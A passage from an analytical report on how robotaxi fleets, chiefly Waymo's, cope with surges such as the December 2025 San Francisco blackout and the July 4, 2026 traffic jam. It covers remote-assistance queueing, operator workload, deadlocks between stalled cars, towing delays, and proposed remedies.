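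*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, makes a similar distinction for a much smaller group. It reports how often a person had to step in while one robot practised tasks such as handling a test tube, and estimates from this that ten robots would take up between 8.5 and 31 percent of one person's time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". It proposes staggering the robots' schedules so that fewer need help at once, though the experiment didn't test this. Staggering schedules wouldn't help a robotaxi company during a power cut, because the cut affects many cars at the same time.

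### What pressure does to the agents

The arithmetic so far assumes that an agent always works at the same speed and answers correctly. But an agent who takes a new request first has to understand an unfamiliar street. Crandall and colleagues called the time this takes the switching interval, and in their model a robot's performance can keep falling until the operator has caught up. In a thesis on how long this takes for automated vehicles, Mutzenich (2022) assumes that remote operators will inevitably know less about the scene than someone in the car.

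One way to speed it up is to show the operator what happened just before the request. *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* reports an experiment with a team of construction robots in which the replays varied in length and content, and the results favoured replays of 5 to 10 seconds. Waymo's agents can also rewind the video. If watching it added 10 seconds to the 30 assumed for a normal day, fan-out would fall from 121 to 91. The added time matters little when most agents are free, but every extra second lengthens the queue when all of them are busy.

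A company could try to handle a surge by giving each agent several cars at once. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), Colley, Westhauser and colleagues tested this with 23 people in a simulation. Between one and four automated cars approached road works at the same time, and each participant had two minutes to guide them all through. Participants could control only one car at a time, though they could watch a second. They used three methods: choosing one of several paths the car suggested, placing points for it to follow, or drawing its path with the mouse.

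With more cars, participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. Their average workload score, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.50 with one car to 7.77 with two, 8.85 with three and 9.54 with four. They also guided the cars less accurately. Adjusted for each car's progress, deviation from the middle of the lane was 17 to 34 percent greater with several cars than with one. In trials before the main study, the researchers had already found that handling four cars was highly demanding.

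Cars waited least when operators chose a suggested path. This method had an average workload score of 6.06, compared with 9.74 for drawing a path. Drawing also left the most requests unresolved, especially with four cars. Motional's agents approve or correct a plan that the car sends, which resembles choosing a suggested path.

The participants were mostly of student age and had no experience of remote operation, so trained agents should do better. The simulation had no network delay, though, which made the task easier than real work. The main limit is that a person can guide only one car at a time, and training can't change that. If an agent is given four cars, three of them wait on the agent's screen instead of in the company's queue, and the agent has more to keep track of.

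In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), participants monitored automated ground and aerial vehicles during hazards. They rated their workload higher in more demanding situations, with both kinds of vehicle. Adding touch signals to the display improved their awareness without adding to their workload, so better equipment can help.

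*Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios* reports a user study at the German Aerospace Center in which heart rate changed with how often tasks came, while some measures of skin conductance changed with how complex they were. A blackout may make tasks both more frequent and more complex, increasing the strain on operators. The researchers hope such signals could show when an operator needs support, but during a surge every colleague who could help may also be busy.

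One person can supervise more robots when each robot needs little attention. *GURU* (2026), a paper partly about supervising teams of drones, cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The supervisor's measured workload still repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

None of these studies measures how often experienced robotaxi agents give wrong answers during a surge. Agents do sometimes make mistakes, as one did in misreading the school bus in Austin, though nothing suggests that a surge caused that error. In the blackout example, agents give 35 answers a minute, or 2,100 an hour. If pressure raised the share of wrong answers from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, agents would give about two wrong answers an hour, and some of those could send a car into a dark intersection at the wrong moment. A company that tells its agents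 to work faster during a blackout should account for that risk.

### Which car to help first

When there aren't enough agents, a person or a system has to decide which car gets help next. Smith said he had seen inadequate systems for this across the industry. He listed the steps as assessing, triaging, queuing, assigning and reassigning requests. He argued that doing them poorly "could create spiraling delays" worse than those the shortage alone would cause.

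Reassignment can cause this in the blackout example. If every request changes hands once and the second agent needs 30 seconds to understand the scene, handling time rises from 2 minutes to 2.5. The agents then clear 28 requests a minute instead of 35, and the delay grows from 20 minutes to nearly 26.

Long delays can also create more work. If a car sent its request 20 minutes ago, the traffic around it may be quite different by the time an agent looks. If a quarter of the answers no longer solve the problem and each of those cars needs another 2 minutes of an agent's time, the average handling time rises to 2.67 minutes and the delay to more than 27 minutes. Even more requests may then be out of date, so the delay keeps growing. Passengers and police officers who phone about a stuck car add to the work if the same agents have to answer them, as may have happened at Waymo in December.

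Triage can't shorten the average wait, because the agents still clear 35 requests a minute, but it can greatly shorten the most important waits. Suppose one request in 20 comes from a car blocking an ambulance, a fire engine or a bus. If the agents answer requests in the order they arrive, that car waits nearly 18 minutes like all the others. If they answer it first, it waits a few seconds, and the other cars wait about one minute longer on average.

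The company can move urgent cars to the front of the queue without interrupting any agent. With 70 agents who take 2 minutes per request, one becomes free about every 1.7 seconds. Avoiding interruptions matters because *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a research review, warns that giving priority to a new request while an operator is handling another has important effects on the operator's workload.

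The difficulty is knowing which cars are urgent before a person looks at them. If an agent spent 10 seconds sorting each request, the average delay would rise by about two minutes. Software could do the sorting instead. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses compact data messages from a fleet's cars to identify which ones are likely to need an operator. The compact messages might also reduce the load on a weak phone network. But a car that needs an operator isn't necessarily blocking anyone, and a car that detects a siren behind it may not be able to detect that it is holding up an ambulance. A direct link to the city's dispatchers would supply some of the missing information.

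Triage also has to account for how the cars affect each other. In pictures of the San Francisco blackout, Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, the company may have to free certain cars first. Otherwise, an agent may spend two minutes on a car that still has nowhere to go. Smith suggested that such jams are hard for a system that treats each car as independent. A queue sorted only by waiting time would have this weakness.

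### Can a company add agents fast enough?

Jain replied to the supervisors that Waymo has "dynamic systems where we can increase the supply of remote assistance accordingly", KQED reported. Adding operators is a reasonable way to handle a busy Friday night or a large concert, and it could also handle a moderate blackout. Under the example's assumptions, doubling the staff from 70 to 140 would raise the saturation point to 350 cars, which would be enough for a blackout that affected 300.

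With 800 cars, Waymo would need 250 agents on top of the 70 on duty, or 320 in total. Doubling the staff would cut the delay from 20 minutes to about 8, but 590 cars would still be stopped. Waymo might not employ 320 agents. Keeping 70 on duty day and night requires about 294 people working 40 hours a week, so there would be too few even if all of them came in at once. Waymo hasn't said how many agents it employs in total, and it may have other staff who could help.

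The extra agents would also have to start very quickly, because most of the 800 cars in the example stop within ten minutes. An agent who has to travel to a centre will probably take longer, and one who can work from home still has to notice the message and log in. Waymo's centres in the Philippines may help, because 5 p.m. in San Francisco is 9 a.m. there in winter, so off-duty agents are more likely to be awake. But even agents who start after half an hour will find hundreds of requests waiting, some out of date.

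Waymo could keep 320 agents on duty at all times, but on a normal day its 3,000 cars would keep each agent busy for only about 8 percent of the shift. This would add cost, and *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns that too little work can make operators less vigilant. A company would therefore have to give the extra agents other work that they could drop at once, and enough practice to stay competent.

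The December backlog supports these doubts about Jain's answer. San Francisco supervisor Myrna Melgar said Waymo's support infrastructure is "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The gap between the example's two saturation points, 8,470 cars and 175, supports her view.

The more promising remedy is Waymo's software update, which the company said would let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", according to the Cyprus Mail. In the example, 70 agents can manage the blackout if each car needs help every 30 minutes instead of every 3. At the old rate, even 320 agents leave 320 cars standing. With the update, the cars will make more decisions at dark intersections without a person checking them, so the software has to be good enough to justify that. Waymo hasn't published how often its updated cars send requests in a power cut, so nobody outside the company can work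 out how many agents it would need for the next one.

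## How stopped cars block each other and the street

Even when an agent answers a car's request correctly, the car may stay stuck because another stopped car is in its way. Cars from the same fleet seldom meet in a small pilot but meet constantly when there are several hundred of them.

A group of n cars contains n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so a 30-car pilot has 435. The 829 Waymo cars that entered the San Francisco blackout area in December 2025 had 343,206, which is about 790 times as many pairs from about 28 times as many cars.

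Cars can block each other only when they are close together. Suppose a city has 5,000 blocks and intersections, and each car is equally likely to be at any of them. On average, the pilot has 0.09 pairs of cars in the same place at any moment, and the fleet has 69. Groups of three increase even faster with fleet size. The fleet has about four such groups at any moment, while the pilot has one only about 1/6,200 of the time.

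These numbers depend on how close together the cars are. If a company covers 28 times the area with 28 times the cars, it has only 28 times as many meetings between cars. But robotaxis go where their riders go, so a big event can bring dozens of them to a few streets. On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in one parking area near a fireworks show, according to a photo caption in KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). There were more pairs of cars in that parking area than the pilot has in its whole city.

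### A circle of waiting cars

In a deadlock, each car waits for another to move, and the last waits for the first. For example, three robotaxis might stop at a small roundabout, one beside each of its three exits. Car A needs the exit blocked by B, B needs the exit blocked by C, and C needs the exit blocked by A. Each will move only when the space ahead is empty, so none ever moves. Human drivers would probably get out of this by waving to each other and creeping forward together.

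Suppose car A is blocking an ambulance. A and B have rolled too far forward to turn into the exits beside them and have no room to back up, but C can still turn into its own. An agent cannot free A first, because B is in the way and cannot move until C does. The agent has to send C out by the exit beside it, although that is the wrong way for its trip. B can then leave, followed by A. If a fourth car, D, is blocking C's exit, D has to move before any of them. The agent therefore has to start with a car that may not seem urgent, and the most urgent car gets out last.

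Remote assistance that treats each car separately can miss that stopped cars are blocking each other, as Smith suggested after the blackout. Requests from cars A, B and C may go to three different agents, each of whom sees the street from only one car. Each agent sees a vehicle ahead and may sensibly tell the car to wait.

The wasted effort grows quickly with the number of cars. Suppose the cars can get out in only one order, one agent is working on them, and each attempt takes 2 minutes whether or not it succeeds. Four cars take 8 minutes in the right order. If the agent picks cars at random, they take an average of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 attempts, or 20 minutes. Ten cars take 20 minutes in the right order and an average of 55 attempts, or nearly two hours, at random. A real agent would notice some of the obstructions, so the random figures are close to the worst case.

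Computer scientists have long studied the same problem, called deadlock, in programs that wait for each other's memory or files. A deadlock needs four conditions, and removing any one of them ends it. For cars, the conditions are that two cars cannot occupy the same space, each car keeps its space while it waits, nobody removes a waiting car, and the cars wait for one another in a circle. A car can give up its space by backing up, or a tow truck or police officer can remove it. Software that tracks all the cars could look for these circles before they close.

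### Lines behind one car

The documented cases include small groups as well as long lines. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) links to an earlier story about a "standoff" between three Waymo cars that caused a traffic jam in the city. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that drivers in Atlanta filmed themselves stuck behind three Waymo cars stopped at an intersection over the July 4 weekend. Neither account explains what each car was waiting for, so these may not have been true deadlocks.

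A line of stopped cars is probably more common than a circle, and it is easier to clear because the cars behind can leave once the one in front does. In the blackout, Waymo cars made the gridlock worse by queueing behind each other, according to Hoodline's *San Francisco Grapples with Traffic Chaos as Waymo's Autonomous Vehicles Stall* (2025). Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, said that when the first car in a long line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights", as quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

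On the night of July 4, a Waymo sat disabled at Lake Street and Arguello Boulevard. Other robotaxis lined up behind it instead of driving around it, and traffic backed up into the Presidio, the large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, SFist reports. Andy Nikolaeff, a resident, watched human drivers slowly realize that the Waymos weren't moving and pass them one by one.

The waiting robotaxis may have classified the disabled car as the end of an ordinary queue. In heavy traffic, stopping behind a stopped car is usually right, and a human driver often needs a minute to realise that something is wrong. Koopman told the New York Times, in a report The Star republished, that the cars often do not detect that they are in trouble and so do not request help. If that happened at Lake and Arguello, the cars in the line sent no requests for agents to answer, and adding agents would not have helped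 them.

### The Fourth of July in San Francisco

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's northern waterfront that evening to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. The city had closed the bridge to traffic, and the Presidio has few ways in or out. Mayor Daniel Lurie had encouraged people to take public transport, walk, bike or use a ride-hailing service.

Waymo seemed prepared. It sent an employee to the city's Emergency Operations Center and agreed to limit where riders could hail its cars. Fire chief Dean Crispen said the company also had a team that could take manual control of stuck cars.

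The emergency centre was already receiving reports of stalled Waymo cars more than two hours before the show was due to start at 9:30 p.m. Several of these cars ran out of battery power, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic. The cars were stuck for two hours, according to a letter from the city's emergency management department that The Star cites.

The jam got much worse as people left. Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that by the end of the show robotaxis had stopped in travel lanes, blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill, trapping Muni shuttle buses. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a long line of stalled Waymos blocked Edie Road, a connecting road in the Presidio. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports that others got stuck in a roundabout. Dave Guingona, who spent two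 hours in the jam, saw people get out of their cars to shout at empty Waymos. Some drivers were stuck behind the robotaxis for more than three hours.

Many people nearby also lost phone service. Koopman pointed out to ABC7 San Francisco that if the cars lost it too, they could not have reached an agent. Waymo blamed the traffic in its statements and did not mention the network. A lost signal can't be ruled out as a contributing cause, but the only evidence for it is that people nearby lost service.

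### How many cars got stuck

The published counts range from "several" to "dozens", partly because people were counting different things. Jermaine Ellis, who filmed the jam, saw about 20 Waymos get stuck. The photo caption gives more than 30 for the parking area alone. Depending on how many cars were in both counts, the total could be anywhere from little more than 30 to about 50 or more. Most news reports used "dozens", which fits that whole range.

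Waymo said the congestion had disrupted "several" of its vehicles and declined to give a number. "Several" is hard to reconcile with more than 30 cars in a single car park, unless the company left out cars that sat in traffic and drove away when it cleared. Waymo also did not say how many cars ran out of power or how many its staff had to move.

Even 50 cars would be only about 4 percent of Waymo's San Francisco fleet of roughly 1,200. The stopped cars caused so much trouble because they were close together on roads with few alternative routes.

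### How a battery runs flat in a jam

Waymo confirmed that idling had emptied the batteries, although electric cars use little energy when they stand still. If a car has an 80 kWh battery and draws 3 kW for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, a full charge would last about 27 hours. A three-hour jam would use 9 kWh, or about 11 percent of the battery, so only a car that entered the jam with less than that would run out of charge.

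A large fleet usually has some cars with too little charge to stand in a jam for three hours. If charge levels are spread evenly between 5 and 95 percent, about 7 percent of the cars are that low, so three or four of 50 jammed cars would run flat. A pilot with two cars in the same jam would have about a one in seven chance that at least one ran flat. The jam also keeps cars that need charging from reaching a charger.

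A robotaxi stuck in traffic keeps draining its battery because its computers and sensors must stay on for it to move when the traffic does, whereas the driver of an ordinary electric car can switch nearly everything off and wait. Once the battery is flat, remote advice no longer helps and a police officer who gets in cannot drive the car away, so it needs a tow truck. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that Waymo staff and local authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to get into the jam and remove the cars.

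### Waymo's account and the city's

Waymo attributed the trouble to severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. It said many of its cars drove away on their own when the traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge and needed towing. A spokesperson later acknowledged that the cars had "contributed to congestion" in the Presidio.

The city agrees that traffic was extremely heavy but puts more of the blame on the cars. Lurie wrote that the cars were struggling with the traffic and pedestrians even before the fireworks. Chang (2026), who heads the county's transportation authority, summarizes his letter in *Executive Director's Report* as saying that the cars obstructed traffic even though Waymo had coordinated with the city in advance.

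The explanation about road closures is only partly convincing. The city announced the show on June 15 and many of the closures within days, according to Underscore SF's *SF's Fleet of Self-Driving Cars Prove Their Biggest Ops Are Fireworks*, which draws on SFGate's reporting. So Waymo had more than two weeks to add those closures to its maps. Police may have closed other streets that night without warning, but Waymo has not said which closures its cars were unprepared for.

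*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo also pointed out it had served the Super Bowl, World Cup games and the NBA All-Star Weekend. This is some evidence that a large crowd alone doesn't stop the cars. But the Presidio had a closed bridge on one side and few roads out on the others, so success at a stadium may be weak evidence of how the cars would do there.

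### What the crowd would have caused anyway

San Francisco would have had a terrible evening even without robotaxis. Viktoriya Wise, who directs the streets division of the city's transport agency, said the system could not handle that many people in a corner of the city with weak transit. Stella Lochman boarded a bus near Fort Mason after 11 p.m. that moved less than a block in 45 minutes, and she blamed drivers who were breaking traffic rules. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that the gridlock stranded many people in the Marina district until the early hours. Streetsblog SF's opinion article *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit Behind the July 4th* (2026) criticises Waymo but puts most of the blame on poor transit.

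Uber, which competes with Waymo, told city supervisors that a few Waymo obstructions had affected the whole road network. By its figures, 66 percent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less by 9 p.m., about twice the share on a busy air show day the previous October. But these figures can't separate the Waymos' effect on traffic from the crowd's. At 9 p.m. the crowd was still there for the show, and stalled Waymos had been on the streets for at least an hour and a half.

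Suppose 600 vehicles an hour can leave by one road, but a robotaxi stops in the lane and only 200 an hour can get past it. After 30 minutes, 200 vehicles that should have left are still in the queue. Once the robotaxi moves, they take 20 minutes to clear, so everyone behind them gets home 20 minutes later. If the robotaxi stays for two hours, the delay grows to 80 minutes.

But if a jam farther along the road lets out only 150 vehicles an hour, the stopped robotaxi adds no delay, because the traffic behind it could not have moved any faster. The robotaxi starts to delay traffic if it is still in the lane, perhaps with a flat battery, when the jam clears.

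The crowd therefore probably caused most of the delay across northern San Francisco, while the Waymos made it much worse in particular places, such as Edie Road and the intersection of Lake and Arguello. The Waymos probably did the most harm late in the evening, when other traffic could otherwise have started moving. Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, took a similar view when he called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". Nobody has published the traffic counts needed to measure the Waymos' share of the delay.

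### Why the tow truck comes late

Waymo has its own roadside crews but also hires independent tow operators through an app called Honk. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on Washington Post reporting, the operators do not get a stuck car's exact location. One said his crews could spend between 10 minutes and an hour looking for it. In a line of 20 identical cars, they might also have trouble identifying the broken-down one.

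Waymo's cars have all-wheel drive, so a tow operator has to bring a flatbed truck. Waymo offers $60 to $80 on the app for a job that normally costs much more. Operators can refuse, and on a busy night they may have better-paid work. During the blackout, San Francisco's towing companies received many Waymo requests at once, as the remote agents did.

Towing takes far longer in a traffic jam. A truck three miles away needs 9 minutes to arrive at 20 mph but 90 minutes at 2 mph. If carrying the car out through the same traffic is just as slow, one tow takes at least three hours and pays no more than $27 an hour. A flatbed that carries one car at a time would need more than 12 hours to remove four.

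On July 4, this produced a deadlock like the one in the roundabout. The stalled cars could not be removed until a tow truck arrived, the tow truck could not get through until traffic moved, and some of the traffic could not move until the stalled cars were gone. City officials said tow trucks took hours to reach the disabled cars because of the congestion, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. A tow truck already parked inside the Presidio would have avoided much of this delay.

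### When police and firefighters do the work

Police and firefighters are often already at the scene where a robotaxi stops, and they can't always wait for Waymo's crew. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management director, told the March 2026 hearing that police had helped clear Waymo cars from at least four intersections during the blackout. Officers called Waymo or a tow truck, and sometimes moved the cars themselves, according to Futurism. Briefly's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* quotes her as saying that this use of her crews was not "tenable".

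Local News Matters points out that the city has no easy way to measure what this help costs. The hours would be fairly simple to estimate, since four firefighters spending 15 minutes moving a car adds up to one hour of paid work. The more serious problem is that their engine is unavailable for those 15 minutes. On most nights this does no harm, but on a bad night someone could die. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles.

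San Francisco's fire crews took more than 500 calls on the night of July 4, but Lurie wrote that no major emergency had occurred. He added that if one had, responders would have met the same gridlock.

Officials from San Francisco and Austin also told NHTSA in a private meeting that Waymo cars were freezing during incidents, according to AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*. San Francisco's officials said the cars were getting worse again after earlier improvements, and the head of the city's fire department said they were now frequently blocking fire stations. Even one car in front of a station can hold up every engine inside.

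Officials told NHTSA that a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance for about two minutes. It may have been the car that a police officer drove away from the scene of a shooting there. The delay was far shorter than the 40 minutes an ambulance lost in the San Francisco blackout, because one person could get in and move the car. But two minutes can matter to someone who is bleeding heavily. In its questions about the blackout, California counted only stops of two minutes or more as stoppage events, so a car that blocked an ambulance for 90 seconds would not have appeared in those figures.

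## How operators can prepare for events a pilot never meets

Within days of the December 2025 blackout, Waymo began changing the procedures that had left its cars waiting at dark intersections. The most important change lets a car cross more of those intersections without a remote agent. Other remedies keep cars away from trouble, move them out of the traffic lane while they wait, or send people and trucks to them sooner.

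### Telling the cars about an outage

Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission in January 2026 that it could now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests about dead traffic signals. Waymo didn't explain the method in its filing, but simple probability shows why one message could greatly reduce those requests.

When a car detects no light at a signal, either the signal is dead or the cameras have missed its light, perhaps because of low sun. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dead, and the cameras miss a lit one equally often. The two explanations are then about equally likely, so it makes sense for the car to request confirmation. In a blackout that has killed half the signals, a signal that looks dead is actually lit only about once in 10,000 times. The car can then treat the intersection as a four-way stop without help, even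 though its cameras are no better than before.

This remedy requires only a power company's outage map or a pattern in the requests from the operator's own cars, but it can fail when that information is out of date. Power returns in stages. Suppose 99 in 100 signals are working again while the company still marks the region as half dark. About 1 in 100 signals that look dead to a car would then be lit, which is 100 times the error rate the car calculates, and cross traffic at those intersections may have a green light.

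Waymo has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in these requests. Such an alert is easy to design for a large fleet. If three requests an hour about dead signals are normal, five within five minutes would occur by chance only a few times a year. An alert set at that threshold would go off about 40 seconds into a surge of 1,400 requests spread over three hours. But in December Waymo kept offering rides after it could see the surge. An alert saves time only if the company has decided in advance how to respond and has authorized the person on duty to do so.

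### When a car should decide alone

A car that sends agents fewer requests has to be right more often on its own. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, agents would have checked 1,400 dark crossings during the blackout. If the update cuts that to 140, the cars make the other 1,260 decisions without a check. If they get one in 1,000 wrong, they would make an average of 1.26 wrong crossings in a day, compared with 0.13 if agents had checked those decisions and made one error in 10,000.

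Those 1,260 crossings would also be harder than average, because the cars sent requests about the ones they were least certain of. The thousands of dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed successfully are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would handle these harder crossings. An operator can collect better evidence by recording what each car would have done on its own, before the agent answers, and comparing that with the answer. By the rule of three, 3,000 comparisons without an error would put the error rate below one in 1,000. Getting it below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 error-free comparisons, or about 21 blackouts like December's at the assumed rate, so most of the comparisons have to come from simulation.

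Waiting for an agent's answer also does harm, and longer queues do more of it. Suppose an operator judges one wrong crossing to be as bad as 10,000 minutes of a car blocking an intersection, and that agents are always right. If an answer takes 10 seconds, a request is worthwhile whenever the car's chance of error is above one in 60,000. If it takes 20 minutes, that chance must be above one in 500. A threshold that suits a pilot would therefore make cars ask for help far too often during a backlog.

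The software could adjust the setting to the current wait, but the company would then accept riskier crossings because it had too few staff. The company avoids this choice if its cars can park while they wait.

### One answer for many cars

When an agent confirms that a signal is dead, the answer usually helps only one car, and the next car to arrive may send the same request. Suppose the 7,000 crossings took place at 200 intersections and each intersection produced seven requests. If the first answer at each intersection served every later car, agents would give 200 answers instead of 1,400. Waymo goes further when it marks a whole region, because one decision then covers every signal in it.

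The saving grows with the fleet because the number of shared answers depends on the number of intersections, not the number of cars. Ten times as many cars would send 14,000 separate requests but still need only 200 shared answers. But signals come back on, so answers have to expire. If each one lasts an hour and the outage lasts six, agents may have to give 1,200 answers. That is only slightly fewer than the 1,400 requests from the present fleet, but far fewer than the 14,000 from the larger one.

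A shared answer also spreads mistakes. With one error in 10,000 answers, the average number of wrong crossings stays at 0.14, but they now come in groups of seven at the same intersection. Sharing therefore suits lasting facts about a place, such as a closed street, but not judgements about a single moment. When an agent in Michigan failed to recognise a loading school bus in Austin, one Waymo car drove past it. If the system had shared that answer, any Waymo behind that car could also have passed the bus.

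### Which cars to free first

An operator knows where all its cars are, so its software could detect that 19 of them are waiting behind one and move that car's request to the front of the queue for agents. One answer from an agent might then free all 20 cars. This requires new software but no extra agents.

Under strict priority, a passenger stuck on a quiet street could wait all evening if urgent requests keep arriving, so a car's priority should rise the longer it waits.

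An operator's data don't show everything a car is blocking. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it contact support, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site that summarised a Fast Company investigation. A knock from an officer or a message from a dispatcher is good evidence that the car is in somebody's way, so the system could move the car up the support queue.

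### Taking cars off the road early

According to GSMinfo, Waymo suspended rides during the blackout after Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, demanding it. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that Waymo's spokespeople confirmed the contact but described it as coordination with the city. Either way, a message between a mayor and an executive is a slow and unreliable way to trigger a suspension.

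Waymo acted sooner in November 2026. A spokesman said that when a storm reached San Francisco on November 18, the company had been tracking it for hours, had reduced the number of cars on the road and was in touch with the emergency agencies, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo suspended service shortly after 11 a.m., but some cars were already blocking flooded streets, and Lurie later counted at least five that had got stuck. That is few compared with December, but how good the result was depends on how many cars were still driving, since five stuck out of 50 would be poor.

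Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the rain started. The pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, because of storm forecasts and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026). At that hour, few cars have passengers and the roads to the depots are clear.

Waymo gives about 500,000 paid rides a week, GSMinfo reports. If San Francisco's 1,200 cars provide a proportional share, pausing service there for a day would cancel about 21,000 rides. That loss is modest when the city is asking people to stay at home. It would be much more serious if many residents had come to rely on robotaxis to get out of danger, a possibility that Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, want emergency planners to consider.

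The cars also need somewhere to go. If the depots can take in five cars a minute, 800 cars need 160 minutes. Operators usually have that much warning of a storm, but a blackout starts without notice, and in December Waymo's own facilities lost power. Parking all 829 cars on the street instead would have needed about five kilometres of free kerb.

An operator can also use geofences, or virtual boundaries, to keep cars out of an area. San Francisco now uses them to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo. But if riders walk to the boundary and dozens of cars meet them there, the jam moves a few blocks. Spreading the pick-up points along several streets would help.

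### Leaving the lane before waiting

Infobae reports that one of the Waymo cars in the November flood stopped at Oak and Cole Streets in the lane with the least water. Stopping there probably kept the car safest but obstructed the traffic behind it the most. Another car stopped in a flooded intersection at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue with a passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, inside. She said staff took half an hour to move it into the right-hand lane.

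A car could instead send its request well before the intersection and pull over if no answer comes in time. At 25 mph, a car 200 metres away takes 18 seconds to reach the intersection, which is enough when agents respond in a few seconds. If requests were backed up, the car would wait at the kerb and delay only its passenger.

Parking takes an extra manoeuvre, and the kerb may be full. If a block has 20 parking spaces and each has a 5 percent chance of being free, the car finds at least one 64 percent of the time. If the chance for each space drops to 2 percent, that falls to 33 percent. Several hundred cars looking at once would soon fill the free spaces, and some would end up in bus stops or in front of driveways. A parked car also has to merge back into traffic later, which may prompt another request.

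### Smith's minimum standard

Smith has proposed adding a requirement of this kind to SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. The standard currently accepts a stop in the car's own lane as a minimal risk condition, and Smith wants to set a minimum that the stopped state must meet. If a system pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it would arguably drop from level 4 to level 3, the level for systems that need a person ready to take over.

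Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, so the floor would give them a strong reason to get waiting cars out of traffic. It would also make safety depend less on staffing.

One objection is that the lane is sometimes the safest place to stop. A car in a tunnel may have no shoulder, and a car with a failed sensor might hit a cyclist while pulling over. Smith's comparison with a human driver partly resolves this objection, since a person whose steering had failed would also stop in the lane. But the comparison is hard to turn into a test, because careful drivers also hesitate at a dark intersection, and someone would have to decide how long a pause must last to count as a failure.

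Another objection is that J3016 classifies systems by who does the driving, not by how well they do it. Calling an empty robotaxi level 3 would wrongly imply that somebody on board could take over. This is a good reason to keep the rule out of J3016's definitions, but it doesn't weaken the case for the rule itself. An operator could adopt it now as a design requirement that a car waiting for help must leave the live lane unless a fault or the road prevents it.

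### More people, other networks and waiting tow trucks

The most obvious remedy is to add staff during a surge, and Waymo says it has become better at this. It told the Commission in a filing that incident managers are on duty around the clock and can call on more than 100 specialists in the most serious cases. These people coordinate the company's response, but Waymo doesn't say in the filing that they answer requests from cars. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, wants the government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. A backup centre can replace one that has failed, but it helps in a surge only if its agents are free.

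Surge agents clear a backlog quickly once they start. In the earlier example of 800 cars and 70 agents, another 250 agents would clear almost all waiting requests within ten minutes, but 320 cars would still be stopped at any moment.

Backup communications help cars that lose their phone connection. After the blackout, Smith asked whether Waymo's cars could use several phone networks and some alternative to them. A satellite link is one alternative, but it adds equipment and a subscription to every car, and tall buildings can block the signal.

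The backup link doesn't have to carry video. Two minutes of video at 2 megabits per second comes to 30 megabytes, while an order to park could fit in a kilobyte. An operator could therefore clear hundreds of cars from the road over a link far too weak for remote assistance. The link would be useless if the company's own servers failed, as may have happened in Wuhan, so each car also needs a stored rule, such as parking after a few minutes without contact.

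Tow crews placed in advance help when everything else has failed. If a truck needs 45 minutes per car, 16 trucks can remove 62 cars, the number Waymo retrieved in the blackout, in about three hours. If a traffic jam stretches each job to three hours, finishing in the same time takes 62 trucks, so crews have to be in place before the streets fill up. At an assumed $150 an hour per truck, 16 trucks cost about $19,000 for an eight-hour shift, even if no car gets stuck. An operator can easily justify that for a fireworks show, but would struggle to justify it every day in case of a blackout.

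Two cheaper measures would reduce the need for trucks. Staff on bicycles can get through a jam and drive a car out, if it has a steering wheel and some charge. The operator can also keep cars with low batteries away from big events.

### What July and November 2026 tested

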